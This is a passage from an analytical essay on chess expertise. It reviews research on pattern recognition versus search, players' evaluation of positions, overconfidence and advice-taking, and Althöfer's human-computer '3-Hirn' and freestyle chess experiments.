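Strong players check such ideas by returning to the same move repeatedly and looking a little further each time, which de Groot called progressive deepening. In Gobet's replication, stronger players tended to return to a move immediately, while weaker ones more often switched to another move and came back later. Players who searched deeper on average also chose better moves, and depth alone accounted for about 19% of the variation in move quality. This does not prove that searching deeper improved their choices, because stronger players may be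 better at both. A direct test has to compare the same players' moves with and without time to think.

### Taking away the time to think

Recognizing a pattern is much faster than searching through lines of play. Several researchers have therefore compared fast and slow chess, assuming that fast games limit search but leave recognition intact. If strong players depend mainly on recognition, they should play almost as well in fast games as in slow ones.

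Calderwood, Klein and Crandall reported in 1988 that masters still made fairly good moves at about five seconds per move. This supported the idea that experts find moves by recognition, but the measure of move quality was poor. Two grandmasters graded the moves subjectively, and their grades did not distinguish masters from ordinary club players even in games at normal speed. If the grades did not reflect such a large difference in strength, they could easily have failed to reflect the harm done by playing fast.

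In 1996, Gobet and Simon studied simultaneous matches that Garry Kasparov had played as world champion against teams of up to eight masters and grandmasters. He had much less time for each move than in a normal game, but he still played well enough to rank among about the six best players in the world. Critics pointed out that the paper gave no measure of how much his results varied, so Gobet supplied one using four additional matches. The median performance rating was 2682, and the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points, which is wide enough to hide a considerable loss of strength.

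In 2003, Chabris and Hearst used far more games. They took them from six years of an annual tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played rapid games, at less than 30 seconds a move, and "blindfold" games, without sight of the board. They compared these with the same players' slow games, which allowed about three minutes a move. They used an engine to count blunders, defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one.

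| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Slow | 5.02 |
| Rapid | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | 7.63 |

For a player who makes 40 moves in a game, this is about one blunder every five slow games and one every three or four rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst called the loss substantial and took it as evidence that search is more important than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet, who helped develop the template theory, replied that the same numbers support recognition. He argued that if search were the key to skill, cutting thinking time to a sixth should have raised the number of blunders by much more than 36.5%.

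His argument has a gap, because cutting a player's time by five-sixths reduces the depth of their search by a much smaller fraction. If a player considers four moves at every turn, each further half-move takes four times as long, so a sixfold cut in time reduces depth by only log 6 / log 4, or about 1.3 half-moves. For someone who examined all 30 legal moves each time, the loss would be only about 0.5 half-moves. One might therefore expect a modest rise in blunders from a player who relies on search, too. Gobet himself noted that no theory had predicted how large the rise should be, and that nobody had measured how often weaker players blunder, which would have given a basis for comparison. The cutoff of 1.5 pawns also misses the small errors that he thought decide many games between grandmasters.

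*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) examines whether fast play hurts stronger players more or less than weaker ones. If strong players rely more on recognition, they should suffer less, and the higher-rated player should win fast games even more reliably. But in both online games and world championship matches, rating differences predicted the results less well as time limits became tighter. The paper concludes that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. This result counts against the idea that strong players can do without search. However, fast games may also contain more accidents, such as running out of time in a winning position, which would bring the results of strong and weak players closer together for reasons that have little to do with search.

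Neither side claims that experts use only recognition or only search. The speed studies suggest that a strong player's quick moves are usually sound, and that the player still finds better moves with more time. They do not show how much of chess skill comes from recognition and how much from search.

*The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues of which abilities went with a higher rating. The participants were 51 Mexican university students, all amateurs with 6 to 24 months of basic training. They saw 20 positions from strong players' games and 20 random ones for five seconds each, then rebuilt them. They placed more pieces correctly on the real positions, so even fairly new players benefit from familiar patterns. Accuracy on the real positions was the best predictor of the students' estimated ratings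 and explained 35% of the variation.

For the "deep search" side of the comparison, the researchers used four general tests: recalling a sequence of flashing squares in reverse, sorting cards by changing rules, moving the discs of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and rotating shapes in the mind. None predicted ratings once the researchers took recall of chess positions into account. But none of the tests involves looking ahead in a chess position, so the result does not show that beginners recognize patterns instead of calculating. It may only show that a chess test predicts chess skill better than a general one. The students also had no official ratings, so the researchers estimated them from a test of ten chess puzzles.

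### When a familiar idea hides a better one

The mechanism that quickly brings a good move to mind can also bring the wrong one. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, one short but unusual and the other longer but familiar. They usually chose the longer one. Either mate would win a real game, but the experiment shows that players can stop looking for a better idea once they have thought of one that works.

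In one of Sheridan and Reingold's problems, however, nearly half of the experts chose the familiar move over a better one. Psychologists knew that people can miss a better solution because of a familiar one long before they studied this tendency in chess. Bilalić et al. (2008) relate it to the Gestalt psychologists' distinction between reusing what one already knows and going beyond it to produce something new.

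Position A may involve a similar problem at a lower level of skill. Keeping a strong attacking bishop is a useful rule in most games, but it gives players who know it a reason to pass over the one capture that wins. Learning more chess would not necessarily help them unless they learned when to break the rule.

The same habit could affect someone judging another player's move. A judge who already has a familiar answer in mind may compare the new move with it, find that the new move breaks a rule, and look no further. But seeing the move also removes the main obstacle in position A, which was thinking of it. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, because the players had to find the moves themselves.

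### Judging a move that someone else found

In nearly all of these studies, players chose only among moves they had thought of themselves, so they never judged the moves they missed. This includes experiments on option generation, such as Klein, Wolf and colleagues' *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), where players produced the options before choosing. If an expert in de Groot's study did not mention the bishop capture, nobody showed it to the expert and asked whether it was better than the chosen move.

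Gobet's Swiss players did do something similar before working on position A, in a quiz that gave them 30 seconds to choose between two proposed moves. But the quiz was part of a separate experiment on whether players felt that their actions affected their results, and in his paper Gobet does not compare their answers with how well they later found moves.

The recognition account suggests that a weaker player who lacks the relevant memory may be unable to find a move or to appreciate it when someone else plays it, if the same memory supplies both the idea for the move and the evaluation of what follows. Search can make up for this only where the consequences are concrete. In position A, a club player who was shown the bishop capture could probably work out that two of Black's three ways to recapture lose material. The pawn recapture is harder to judge because Black loses nothing right away.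 The player has to see that a knight that cannot safely move and a bishop with no open diagonal are worth more to White than the bishop White gave up.

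## Experiments in which players judge positions

To judge the pawn recapture in position A, a player has to estimate how much better White stands when neither side has won material. Psychologists can test this skill, called position evaluation, without asking anyone to find a move. They show a player a board, ask who is better off and by how much, and compare the answer with a reference value.

### Early tests with club players

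Dennis Holding, who had disputed de Groot's claim that strong and weak players search alike, published one of the early experiments in 1979. He asked players to evaluate positions and found that higher-rated players gave more correct answers. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the players had three minutes per position.

Neil Charness found a similar result in 1981 when he asked players to judge whether endgame positions were wins, losses or draws. Playing strength predicted accuracy but age did not, according to a summary of the paper on the website CogSci Summaries. Chassy and colleagues write that players had ten seconds to answer, but according to the summary, Charness used ten seconds to separate quick answers from slow ones, so some players evidently took longer.

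The best players in both experiments were in Class A (ratings from 1800 to 2000), so the results compare only club players, not masters.

In a real game, most of the positions a player evaluates are not yet on the board. In 1985, Holding and Pfau asked players to evaluate positions that they could only imagine, and stronger players were better at it. Anyone judging a proposed move faces the same task. A club player shown the bishop capture in position A must picture the board after each recapture before evaluating it, and may picture it incorrectly or misjudge it.

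### Better moves without better evaluations

In 1982, Holding and Reynolds compared memory, evaluation and move choice in 24 players rated from about 1,065 to 2,129. They used random positions so that familiar patterns would give the stronger players little help. The players saw each position for a few seconds and tried to recall it. They also evaluated positions and looked for the best move.

| Measure | Correlation with rating |
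|---|---|
| Recall of the position | .10 |
| Quality of the chosen move | .75 |
| Average position evaluations, on two measures | .15 and .09 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose exactly in line with ratings, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The stronger players chose much better moves, but they remembered the positions no better and apparently evaluated them no better.

Players can choose better moves without evaluating positions better, because an error that is the same after every move does not affect how the moves compare. A player who always underrates White by 200 centipawns still ranks the moves correctly. Another player could evaluate the position correctly but misjudge which move keeps the advantage. A test of position evaluation may therefore be a poor measure of move evaluation, the skill a player needs to recognize a stronger player's move.

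The evidence for the split is weak, though. Holding and Reynolds set the correct values of the positions themselves. If they misjudged a position, anyone who judged it correctly lost marks, and the strongest players were the most likely to judge it correctly. Even random mistakes in the answer key would make a real relationship look weaker. A measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If that share was one half, a true correlation of .50 would be measured as about .35.

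The sample was also small. With 24 players, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of .15 between rating and evaluation runs from about −.27 to .52. The interval for move quality runs from about .50 to .89. Ratings probably did predict move quality better than they predicted evaluation, but evaluation may still have improved with strength. Rescoring the old answers with a modern engine would do much to settle whether it did.

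### Holding's theory and the reply

Holding thought that experiments like this one counted against Chase and Simon's theory that chess skill rests on recognizing familiar patterns. He proposed an alternative, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge). In *Theories of chess skill* (Holding, 1992), he argued that players choose moves by looking ahead and evaluating what they find, and that knowledge supports or sometimes replaces these processes. He concluded that skill relies on thinking ahead rather than pattern recognition.

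Holding's own data do not fit this theory well. Evaluation is one of its three parts, but in the experiment with Reynolds the players' average evaluations hardly varied with their ratings. Holding could answer that what matters is how well players evaluate the positions they reach by searching. The quality of the stronger players' moves suggests that they did this well, but it is not a direct measure of their evaluations.

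Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied to Holding point by point. They conceded that the original theory had made chunks too small and had made storing new information in long-term memory too slow, two faults that templates were meant to correct. The chunks were small partly because Chase and Simon's players picked up pieces by hand, so a chunk could hold no more pieces than a player could grasp at once. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces.

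Gobet and Simon rejected most of Holding's other objections. Holding had argued that many of the patterns Chase and Simon found consisted mostly of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon answered that pawns indicate where to put other pieces, such as a knight in front of an isolated pawn. Holding had also argued that an expert needs far fewer patterns than the theory supposed if one pattern can cover the same group of pieces anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon cited experiments showing that players remember both a group's shape and its location on the board.

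Their main reply was that Chase and Simon's original theory already included search, because it held that players also recognize patterns in the positions they imagine. A test of how well players remember the starting position therefore misses most of the recognition the theory describes. This is a fair answer to Holding and Reynolds' recall result, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a critic would have to measure what players recognize in positions they only imagine.

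Gobet and Simon also complained that SEEK was too vague to make precise predictions. For example, Holding had said that masters play fast chess by quickly identifying a goal and searching around it, but he did not explain how they identify the goal. He also did not say how fast players search or learn.

Holding's theory gives more reason than the recognition account to expect that weaker players can judge stronger play. The general knowledge it describes is less tied to particular positions, so a weaker player might be able to apply it to a move that only a stronger player would have found. None of the experiments the two sides cited tested this directly.

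### Five seconds to evaluate a position

Chassy and colleagues tested much stronger players and gave them much less time. Their 63 participants ranged from candidate masters to world-class grandmasters. Eight were rated above 2700, at a time when only 39 players in the world were, and one was above 2800.

The researchers took 56 positions from recent games between professionals rated about 2600. They avoided games by the very best players, because participants might have read published analysis of those games. No king was in check or about to be mated. Each position appeared on a screen for five seconds, and the player then chose one of seven answers: equal, or a small, clear or decisive advantage for either White or Black. According to the engine Fritz 12, each answer was correct for eight of the positions.

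Each answer's error was the number of steps between it and Fritz's evaluation. If Fritz's evaluation was a decisive advantage for White, answering "clear advantage for White" was an error of 1, and answering "decisive advantage for Black" was an error of 6.

| Group | Players | Average rating | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 |
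| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 |

The better players were clearly more accurate and did not take longer to answer. More than half of all answers came within two and a half seconds of the board disappearing.

How good these scores are depends on what they are compared with, and the paper offers no simple benchmark. The following one is the author's own arithmetic. Someone who answered "equal" every time, without looking at the board, would have an average error of

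(3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 7 = 12/7 ≈ 1.71

The candidate masters, who are stronger than nearly all club players, beat this by only 0.13, or about 8%, while the world-class players beat it by 32%.

A player who always knew which side was better and recognized equal positions, but called every advantage small, would have an average error of 6/7, or about 0.86. The world-class players' average was higher, at 1.17, so even some of the best players in the world must often have picked the wrong side after five seconds or mistaken an advantage for equality. Some of their errors may also come from the answer key, since another engine might have classified positions near the border between "small" and "clear" differently.

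Players made larger errors when one side had a big advantage. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts have less reason to study such positions closely, because they arise less often and the losing side usually resigns. The scale alone would produce the same pattern, because an answer can miss by up to six steps at the ends of the scale but by no more than three in the middle. A player who picked answers at random would have an average error of 3 for a decisive advantage and 1.71 for an equal position.

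The experiment also tested two accounts of how experts judge at a glance. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus held that experts grasp a situation as a whole without identifying its parts. Gobet and Chassy held that experts build the whole picture from chunks and templates, which should take longer on a crowded board. The average error was 1.50 on boards with about 25 pieces and 1.31 on boards with about 16, which supports Gobet and Chassy's account.

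Five seconds is too short for much calculation, and the researchers point out that counting the pieces aloud would take longer. But the stronger players probably benefited from better memory of the position as well as better judgment. De Groot's memory experiments suggest that a grandmaster can still picture nearly the whole board after it disappears, while a weaker player has forgotten part of it. The grandmaster can therefore keep evaluating the position while choosing an answer. Leaving the board on the screen would help separate judgment from memory, although it would also give everyone more time to calculate.

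### Why the result does not extend to amateurs

Chassy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

average error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × rating

According to this line, the error falls by about 0.07 of a step for every 100 rating points. The researchers extended the line and found that the error would reach zero at a rating of 4366, about 1,500 points above Magnus Carlsen's rating in late 2022.

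The line soon gives absurd results when it is extended below 2000. Most chess players have ratings in that range, but nobody in the sample did. At about 1990 the line predicts an error of 1.71, the same as for someone who always answers "equal". At about 1200 it predicts 2.29, the same as for someone who picks answers at random, and below that it predicts that players do worse than random.

Beginners might do badly on this test, but a player with no idea who is ahead can always choose the middle of the scale, so the true relationship between rating and accuracy must flatten out somewhere. An experiment on players rated above 2000 cannot show where. The line also cannot show whether amateurs would judge these positions well if they had several minutes.

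Rating explained 44% of the differences between the players' average errors. Chassy and colleagues contrast this with the figure of only 15% found by Moxley and colleagues, who gave players five minutes to choose a move. Chassy and colleagues argue that evaluation is a better measure of intuition than move choice. These figures do not show that judging depends more on chess skill than finding moves does.

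Rating explains more of the variation when participants span a wider range of strength. It also explains more when each person gives more answers, because lucky and unlucky answers average out over 56 positions. The researchers mention both of these differences, along with the difference in time.

Their own data show how much the length of the test matters. To check that slow answers had not distorted the result, they analyzed the answers separately by response time. Rating explained between 15% and 19% of the variation for answers given in each of the first four seconds, and less than 1% for those given between four and five seconds. The task and the scale were the same, but each player's average rested on fewer answers, which was enough to lower the figure to about what Moxley and colleagues found for moves.

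A fair comparison would have the same people evaluate positions and choose moves, with equal time and equally reliable scoring. In an earlier experiment by Campitelli and Gobet, players looked for the best move after seeing a position for five seconds, and skill also made a large difference.

### Tournament amateurs judge positions

A more recent experiment covers some of the players that Chassy and colleagues left out. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, recruited 102 participants at tournaments in Lebanon. Only 54 had an official rating, averaging 1490. The participants evaluated 20 positions from past games in two rounds of ten. Each round lasted eight minutes, or 48 seconds a position. They chose among four answers: White or Black ahead by either 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

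The researchers split the participants into two halves by rating. The higher-rated half answered 41.8% of the questions correctly, and the lower-rated half 31.2%. Someone who always knew which side was ahead but guessed whether the advantage was large or small would have scored 50% on average. Many participants must therefore have been unsure even about who was ahead, unless they systematically misjudged the size of the advantage.

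Amateurs at this level can evaluate positions better than chance, but the lower-rated half did only slightly better. On the same positions, an International Master rated 2335 got 75% right, while a casual player with no rating got 15%, fewer than expected from guessing. These scores cannot be compared directly with Chassy and colleagues' average errors, because the tests used different scales, positions and times. In both studies, though, stronger players evaluated positions better, and even serious players found the task hard.

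### Refuting one's own plans

A player choosing a move also has to judge their own ideas. Any plan is in effect a claim that a move is good, and the opponent's best reply may prove it wrong. Psychologists have long known that people tend to look for evidence that supports their ideas. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, people hear that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule and try to discover it by proposing other triples. Most suspect something like "even numbers going up by two" and keep proposing triples that fit, so they never find out that the rule is "ascending numbers".

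Cowley and Byrne (2004), in *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, examined whether chess experts are better at finding flaws in their own plans. They analyzed the thinking of five masters, including a grandmaster, and five "experienced novices", chosen at random from a group with an average rating of 1509. Each player thought aloud for up to three minutes about each of three roughly equal positions and then chose a move. The experimenter then read back every line the player had considered and asked whether it turned out well, badly or neither. The engine Fritz 8 evaluated the final position of each line the player had stated in full.

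| Average number of lines per player | Masters | Experienced novices |
|---|---|---|
| Player and engine agreed | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Player too optimistic | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Player too pessimistic | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The masters agreed with the engine on 56% of their lines. The novices agreed on 28%, which is no better than guessing at random among the three possible verdicts.

The difference was also large for bad lines. On average, the masters called 3.2 bad lines bad and 1.6 good, while the novices called 1.2 bad and 2.6 good. When players gave a definite verdict on a line that Fritz rated bad, the masters were right about two-thirds of the time and the novices about one-third. So the novices had looked at the consequences of these bad plans and usually judged them good.

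With five players in each group, these figures are very uncertain. Cowley and Byrne report a p-value of .039 for the difference in how many bad lines players recognized as bad, but they used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .08, above the usual .05 threshold. The difference in how often players mistook bad lines for good ones was not statistically significant even on the one-sided test.

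Each player also evaluated only their own lines. The masters' lines may have ended in positions that were easier to judge, because a master knows when to stop calculating. Giving the novices the masters' lines to evaluate would have shown whether they could recognize good analysis that they had not produced.

Cowley's later account of this research, *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing in Games of Dynamic Equilibrium*, concludes that the players' spoken thoughts support the chunking theory and refute Holding and Reynolds' view. The numbers above are not enough to decide between the two theories, because both predict that masters evaluate their lines better and differ only in how they explain it.

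### Overestimating one's own strength

Players may also misjudge how good they are, which affects how willing they are to trust someone else's move over their own. Chess players have unusually good information about their strength, though, because their federations publish ratings and keep them up to date.

Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries. On average, the players had played in tournaments for 18.8 years and put their true ability 89 Elo points above their actual ratings. By the Elo formula, a player 89 points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of about 0.63. About 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.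 The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were about right.

A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. Ratings can lag behind real strength, especially for someone who is improving quickly, so some of these players may have been right, but this lag is unlikely to explain the optimism of most of them.

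*Unskilled and optimistic* describes an earlier study by Park and Santos-Pinto that found the same pattern in predictions. Chess players forecast their scores before a tournament, and their forecasts were too high on average. Weaker players were more overconfident than stronger ones.

### Do judging and playing need the same skill?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that unskilled people overrate themselves because judging well in a field requires the same skill as doing well in it. As Dunning put it in the APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, "Those lacking expertise lack the expertise they need to recognize that they lack expertise." If this were strictly true of chess, weaker players could not be expected to recognize stronger moves.

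The survey of tournament players fits the pattern that Kruger and Dunning described, and both the APS Observer and UCLA Anderson Review present it as support for them. But it does not support their explanation, because chess players can learn their own strength from their ratings without judging any moves. The weaker players had this information and still thought they were better than their ratings, so something other than an inability to judge chess must have contributed. It may have been wishful thinking, or they may have remembered the games they should have won and forgotten the ones they were lucky to save.

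The experiments on positions test the explanation more directly. Stronger players evaluated better in nearly all of them, as Kruger and Dunning would expect. But they would also do so if playing and judging were separate skills that both improve with practice, just as people who read a lot tend to be better at both spelling and summarizing. Holding and Reynolds' experiment is the main exception, but its answer key is too doubtful for the result to be strong evidence.

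Bouacida and colleagues came closest to asking whether weaker players can recognize better judgment. After participants evaluated ten positions, the researchers showed them an adviser's answers to the same ten and gave them four minutes to change their own. The adviser was either the International Master or the casual player. Some participants knew which one, and the others knew only that each was equally likely. The table shows how often participants kept their own answer when the adviser disagreed.

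| | Master, identified | Casual player, identified | Adviser not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated half | 46.8% | 78.8% | 64.3% |
| Higher-rated half | 52.5% | 83.9% | 79.7% |

Participants who knew the adviser's strength used that information sensibly, but not nearly enough. The master was right on 75% of the positions, so the lower-rated half would have done best by copying all his answers, but they scored only 42.5% after seeing his advice. Bouacida and colleagues estimate that by following advice whenever it was better on average than their own judgment, the lower-rated half could have gained another 30 percentage points and the higher-rated half another 22.

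When participants did not know who the adviser was, the researchers found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. The participants were also too reluctant to follow advice. An adviser equally likely to be either man would be right 45% of the time on average, more often than either half managed alone.

This is fairly strong evidence that amateurs have trouble recognizing a better evaluation, but the advice was only a number. A participant who thought White was slightly ahead and read that Black was far ahead could check the advice only against the board they had just misjudged. A proposed move gives a judge more to check, because they can play it out in their head and look for a reply that refutes it.

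## Matches in which weaker players chose among stronger players' moves

Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and club chess player, spent more than a decade playing real opponents by choosing between moves that chess programs proposed. He had dreamed of writing a program that would beat the world champion, but decided that he had almost no chance of a breakthrough by the usual route. He had also noticed that programs played without a plan when there was nothing to attack. In a 1984 match, the International Master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, by keeping the positions closed until the program weakened itself with aimless moves. Althöfer thought that a person with a plan could help just by choosing among programs' suggestions, as a jury chooses among architects' designs for a stadium.

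### Two programs and a human who chooses

He called the team 3-Hirn, German for "triple brain". For every move, he entered the position into two chess computers, and each proposed a move. If they agreed, he had to play that move. If they disagreed, he had to play one of the two, even if he preferred a third. In principle, this meant he only had to evaluate moves, not generate them.

In *The "Dreihirn"*, Althöfer (1985) reported a first trial against eight club players, using two portable machines, Mephisto II and Mephisto III. The team won 7 games and lost 13, with no draws. Althöfer was then rated between 1900 and 1950 and the machines about 1500, so a stronger player was choosing among weaker players' moves.

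A later list gives the team a performance rating of 1720, which implies that its opponents averaged about 1830. By the Elo formula, one of the machines alone would have scored about 2.6 points out of 20 against them, and Althöfer alone about 12.7. His choices seem to have helped the machines a good deal, but he would probably have scored much higher without the machines.

Althöfer published one game in full, against Axel Boldt, with both machines' proposals for all 33 moves. The proposals matched on 12 moves and differed on 21. Althöfer's policy was to take the sharper move whenever he had a choice. On move 12, for example, one machine proposed moving a bishop and the other proposed taking a pawn with a knight. He took the pawn. On move 13 he could take another pawn with the same knight, attacking Black's queen, or move his other knight to safety. He took that pawn too, and on move 14 he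 again passed up the knight retreat to take a third. White soon had a winning position with two extra pawns.

On move 25, one machine proposed capturing yet another pawn with the queen and the other proposed a check with a knight. Althöfer chose the capture. He later found that moving a rook to e1 would have won directly, but under his own rules he couldn't have played it because neither machine had suggested it.

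Althöfer lost the game three moves later. Black's pieces were aimed at g2, a square next to White's king. Mephisto II proposed moving a knight to c4, and Mephisto III proposed bringing the queen back to h4. Althöfer chose the knight move, and Black took the knight with the queen. Althöfer had completely missed this queen sacrifice and the mate on g2 that went with it. He resigned on move 33. By his own analysis, bringing the queen back to h4 would have left the position unclear.

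To reject the knight move, Althöfer had to find a move for Black, even though he did not have to find one for White. Judging a proposed move often requires finding the opponent's best reply in this way. The machines did not help because they could not calculate the sacrifice either.

### Results with stronger programs

Over the following years Althöfer replaced the machines with better ones while his own rating stayed about the same. Whittington (1996) listed the results in *AEGON news 2*. The last column is the author's own subtraction.

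| Year | Program ratings | Opponents | Games | 3-Hirn's performance | Gain over the stronger program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500 and 1500 | Club players | 20 | 1720 | 220 |
| 1987 | 1800 and 1800 | Strong club players | 20 | 2100 | 300 |
| 1989 | 1960 and 2090 | An International Master rated 2400 | 8 | 2250 | 160 |
| 1992 | 2230 and 2260 | International Masters, FIDE Masters and computers | 25 | 2500 | 240 |
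| 1993 | 2250 and 2260 | Humans at the AEGON tournament | 6 | 2400 | 140 |
| 1994 | 2230 and 2260 | Humans at the Clodra tournament | 6 | 2550 | 290 |
| 1995 | 2450 and 2390 | Grandmaster Lutz, rated 2575 | 8 | 2525 | 75 |
| 1996 | 2370 and 2370 | Humans at the AEGON tournament | 6 | Not yet known | |

Althöfer was stronger than the programs in 1985 and 1987, and only a little weaker in 1989. The trials from 1992 on test a weaker judge, since the programs were then rated about 300 to 500 points above him. A player rated 1950 has an expected score of about 17% against a program rated 2230, and about 5% against one rated 2450.

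In the 45 games from 1992 to 1995, the team's performance averaged about 200 points above the stronger program's rating. In *Intelligent Game Play by Robots*, Althöfer also put the gain at 200 points for a wide range of programs and opponents. If that figure is right, a club player could improve the play of programs that would have beaten him easily, just by choosing between their moves.

Althöfer's descriptions of individual games suggest how he did it. In May 1992 he played ten practice games in three days against Zugzwang, a program running on 256 processors, and won 7.5–2.5. He wrote that he mostly succeeded by choosing openings and moves that avoided tactics, so that he could outplay Zugzwang strategically. In one of his two losses, he realized after Black's eleventh move that he couldn't keep the position closed. Two moves later the team made a pawn advance that he later called probably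 a big blunder, because it opened the position and Zugzwang was much better at tactics than his machines.

Althöfer knew that closed positions suited his team against this opponent, and he could tell which proposal kept the position closed. He could therefore choose between two moves without knowing which was objectively better. A club player can judge whether a move keeps the position closed even when its tactical details are beyond them.

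In a similar game from 1994, the team had a very bad position against a program called Schach 3.0. Althöfer believed that most chess computers would have lost it, but that he found a "secret" path to counterplay by choosing two small advances of the pawn in front of his king. That pawn reached h6 with check on move 44, and the team won. Black had helped by retreating a knight to the wrong square two moves earlier. Althöfer thought any average program could have won for White after that mistake. He did not list the moves he rejected in this game, so readers cannot check whether his choices were better.

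### Whether his choices produced the gain

Whittington warned that the samples were small. For eight games, the usual 95% margin on a performance rating is about 190 points either way, so the individual figures for 1993, 1994 and 1995 mean little. For all 45 games together, the margin is about 80 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 200.

The baseline is a bigger problem. Althöfer took the programs' ratings from a Swedish list based mainly on games between computers, while most of the team's opponents were human. A program's rating on the Swedish scale may be too high or too low for games against humans, and an error of 100 points would halve the gain or raise it by half. The list also describes the 1994 opponents as human, although Schach 3.0 was one of several programs in that tournament.

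The best comparison would be a match in which the programs played the same opponents without Althöfer, but nobody arranged one. When a reader on a computer chess forum asked for such a test, Althöfer (1999) replied that a German magazine had proposed a match between a human-machine team and the program Fritz 5 alone, but had not responded when he made a concrete offer. He expected his strongest kind of team to win by about 6–2.

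Althöfer once ran a control, in 1988, in which a coin toss instead of a human chose between the moves of two programs, Rebel 5 and Forte A. This combination scored 8–8 against Rebel 5 and 8.5–7.5 against Forte A. Mixing the programs at random apparently neither helped nor hurt, which counts against the idea that merely combining two programs produced the gain seen when a human chose. But 32 games leave a margin of error of about 100 rating points, the opponents were the programs themselves, and he did not repeat the test with the stronger programs or with human opponents.

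A simple rule might also have done as well as Althöfer did. When two programs of similar strength agree on a move, that is some evidence that the move is sound, and anyone following the rules of 3-Hirn benefits from it automatically. When they disagree, the position deserves extra attention. Althöfer estimated that programs of equal strength disagree in about 40% of positions, or about 16 times in a 40-move game. A rule could always take the move with the better score, or always trust one program in endgames and the other in attacks, but nobody compared such a rule with his choices.

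In the later games he also watched the programs' searches and used their scores and expected lines of play to choose between moves. At the 1996 AEGON tournament, whose result is missing from the list, he used Rebel 7 and M-Chess 5 without having practiced with them. He called it a terrible tournament and blamed his inability to interpret M-Chess's scores. If that explanation is right, he had been choosing partly by the programs' evaluations rather than by judging the moves himself.

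He also controlled the machines' thinking time, and in 1985 he let them think longer in positions with complicated tactics and stopped them early in quiet ones. This contributed to the play and probably took some chess knowledge, but it improved the moves the machines proposed rather than his choice between them.

For a more direct test, a modern engine could score both proposals in all 21 disagreements in the game against Boldt and show whether Althöfer picked the better one more often than chance would predict. For many later games, he did not record which computer proposed which move, because operating two machines by hand was stressful enough. The test would be most useful for those games, because the programs were stronger than he was, but the missing records make it harder to run.

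### Choosing from longer lists

Althöfer later loosened the rules. In one variant, a single program lists its two or three best moves and the human picks one. A program that must rank several moves searches more slowly and may miss something it would otherwise have found. In another variant, List-3-Hirn, two programs each provide a list.

Althöfer (1998) reported that List-3-Hirn, with himself as the human, beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov, a former candidate for the world championship, 5–3 in an eight-game match. They played shuffle chess, in which the back-row pieces start in random order, so memorized openings were useless. Althöfer later wrote that in normal chess a team like his could not compete at the top level without thorough preparation.

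The result is impressive for a player rated under 2000, but it is weak evidence about his judgment. If two equally strong sides drew half their games, a given side would still score at least 5 out of 8 about 23% of the time. The programs might also have matched Yusupov without any help, because grandmasters lose the benefit of their opening knowledge in shuffle chess, while programs calculate just as well.

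A list of moves is more likely to include the best one, but a judge makes more mistakes when choosing among more options, as calculated earlier. The ranking within each list can partly offset these mistakes. A judge who usually accepts the programs' first choices, and departs from them only for a clear reason, loses little when unsure and can still take advantage of anything the programs missed.

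### Freestyle chess and what humans still add

Althöfer and his former student Timo Klaustermeyer introduced freestyle chess in August 2004, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Players may work in teams and use any programs, databases or advice they like. A team of a human and a computer came to be called a centaur.

In 2005, the first of a series of large online freestyle tournaments attracted grandmasters with powerful computers. Two American amateurs, rated about 1700 and 1400, won it under the name ZackS, using several engines on ordinary computers. Garry Kasparov and others took their victory as a sign that knowing how to work with engines could matter more than being good at chess.

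ZackS, though, could do more than choose between two finished proposals. They could feed an engine any move that interested them, follow its main line, try a different reply and check the position with another engine. This lets a weak player discover that a move fails without being able to see why at the start. The result shows that amateurs can organize a search well enough to beat much stronger players, but it provides little evidence about whether they could recognize a strong move by looking at it.

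*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites an analysis of people who played both in ordinary tournaments and as centaurs, which found no correspondence between their results in the two. The analysts suggested that configuring and operating the machine took different skills, and that chess knowledge mattered little.

Centaurs won most of the eight tournaments in that series, which ended in 2008, although the winning entry in the second used Hydra, a powerful chess machine. But in a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best centaur came third.

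Correspondence chess shows what happens when everyone has a very strong engine and days to think about each move. The international federation for correspondence chess allows engines, and nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. Players still make choices, such as which opening to play and which lines to give more computer time. But if both engines can hold almost any reasonable position, the quality of those choices seldom changes the result.

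Modern games are a discouraging test of human judgment. They are also a poor one, because when two top engines disagree, both moves are usually good enough. An amateur who always picked the worse move might finish with the same score as one who always picked the better move.

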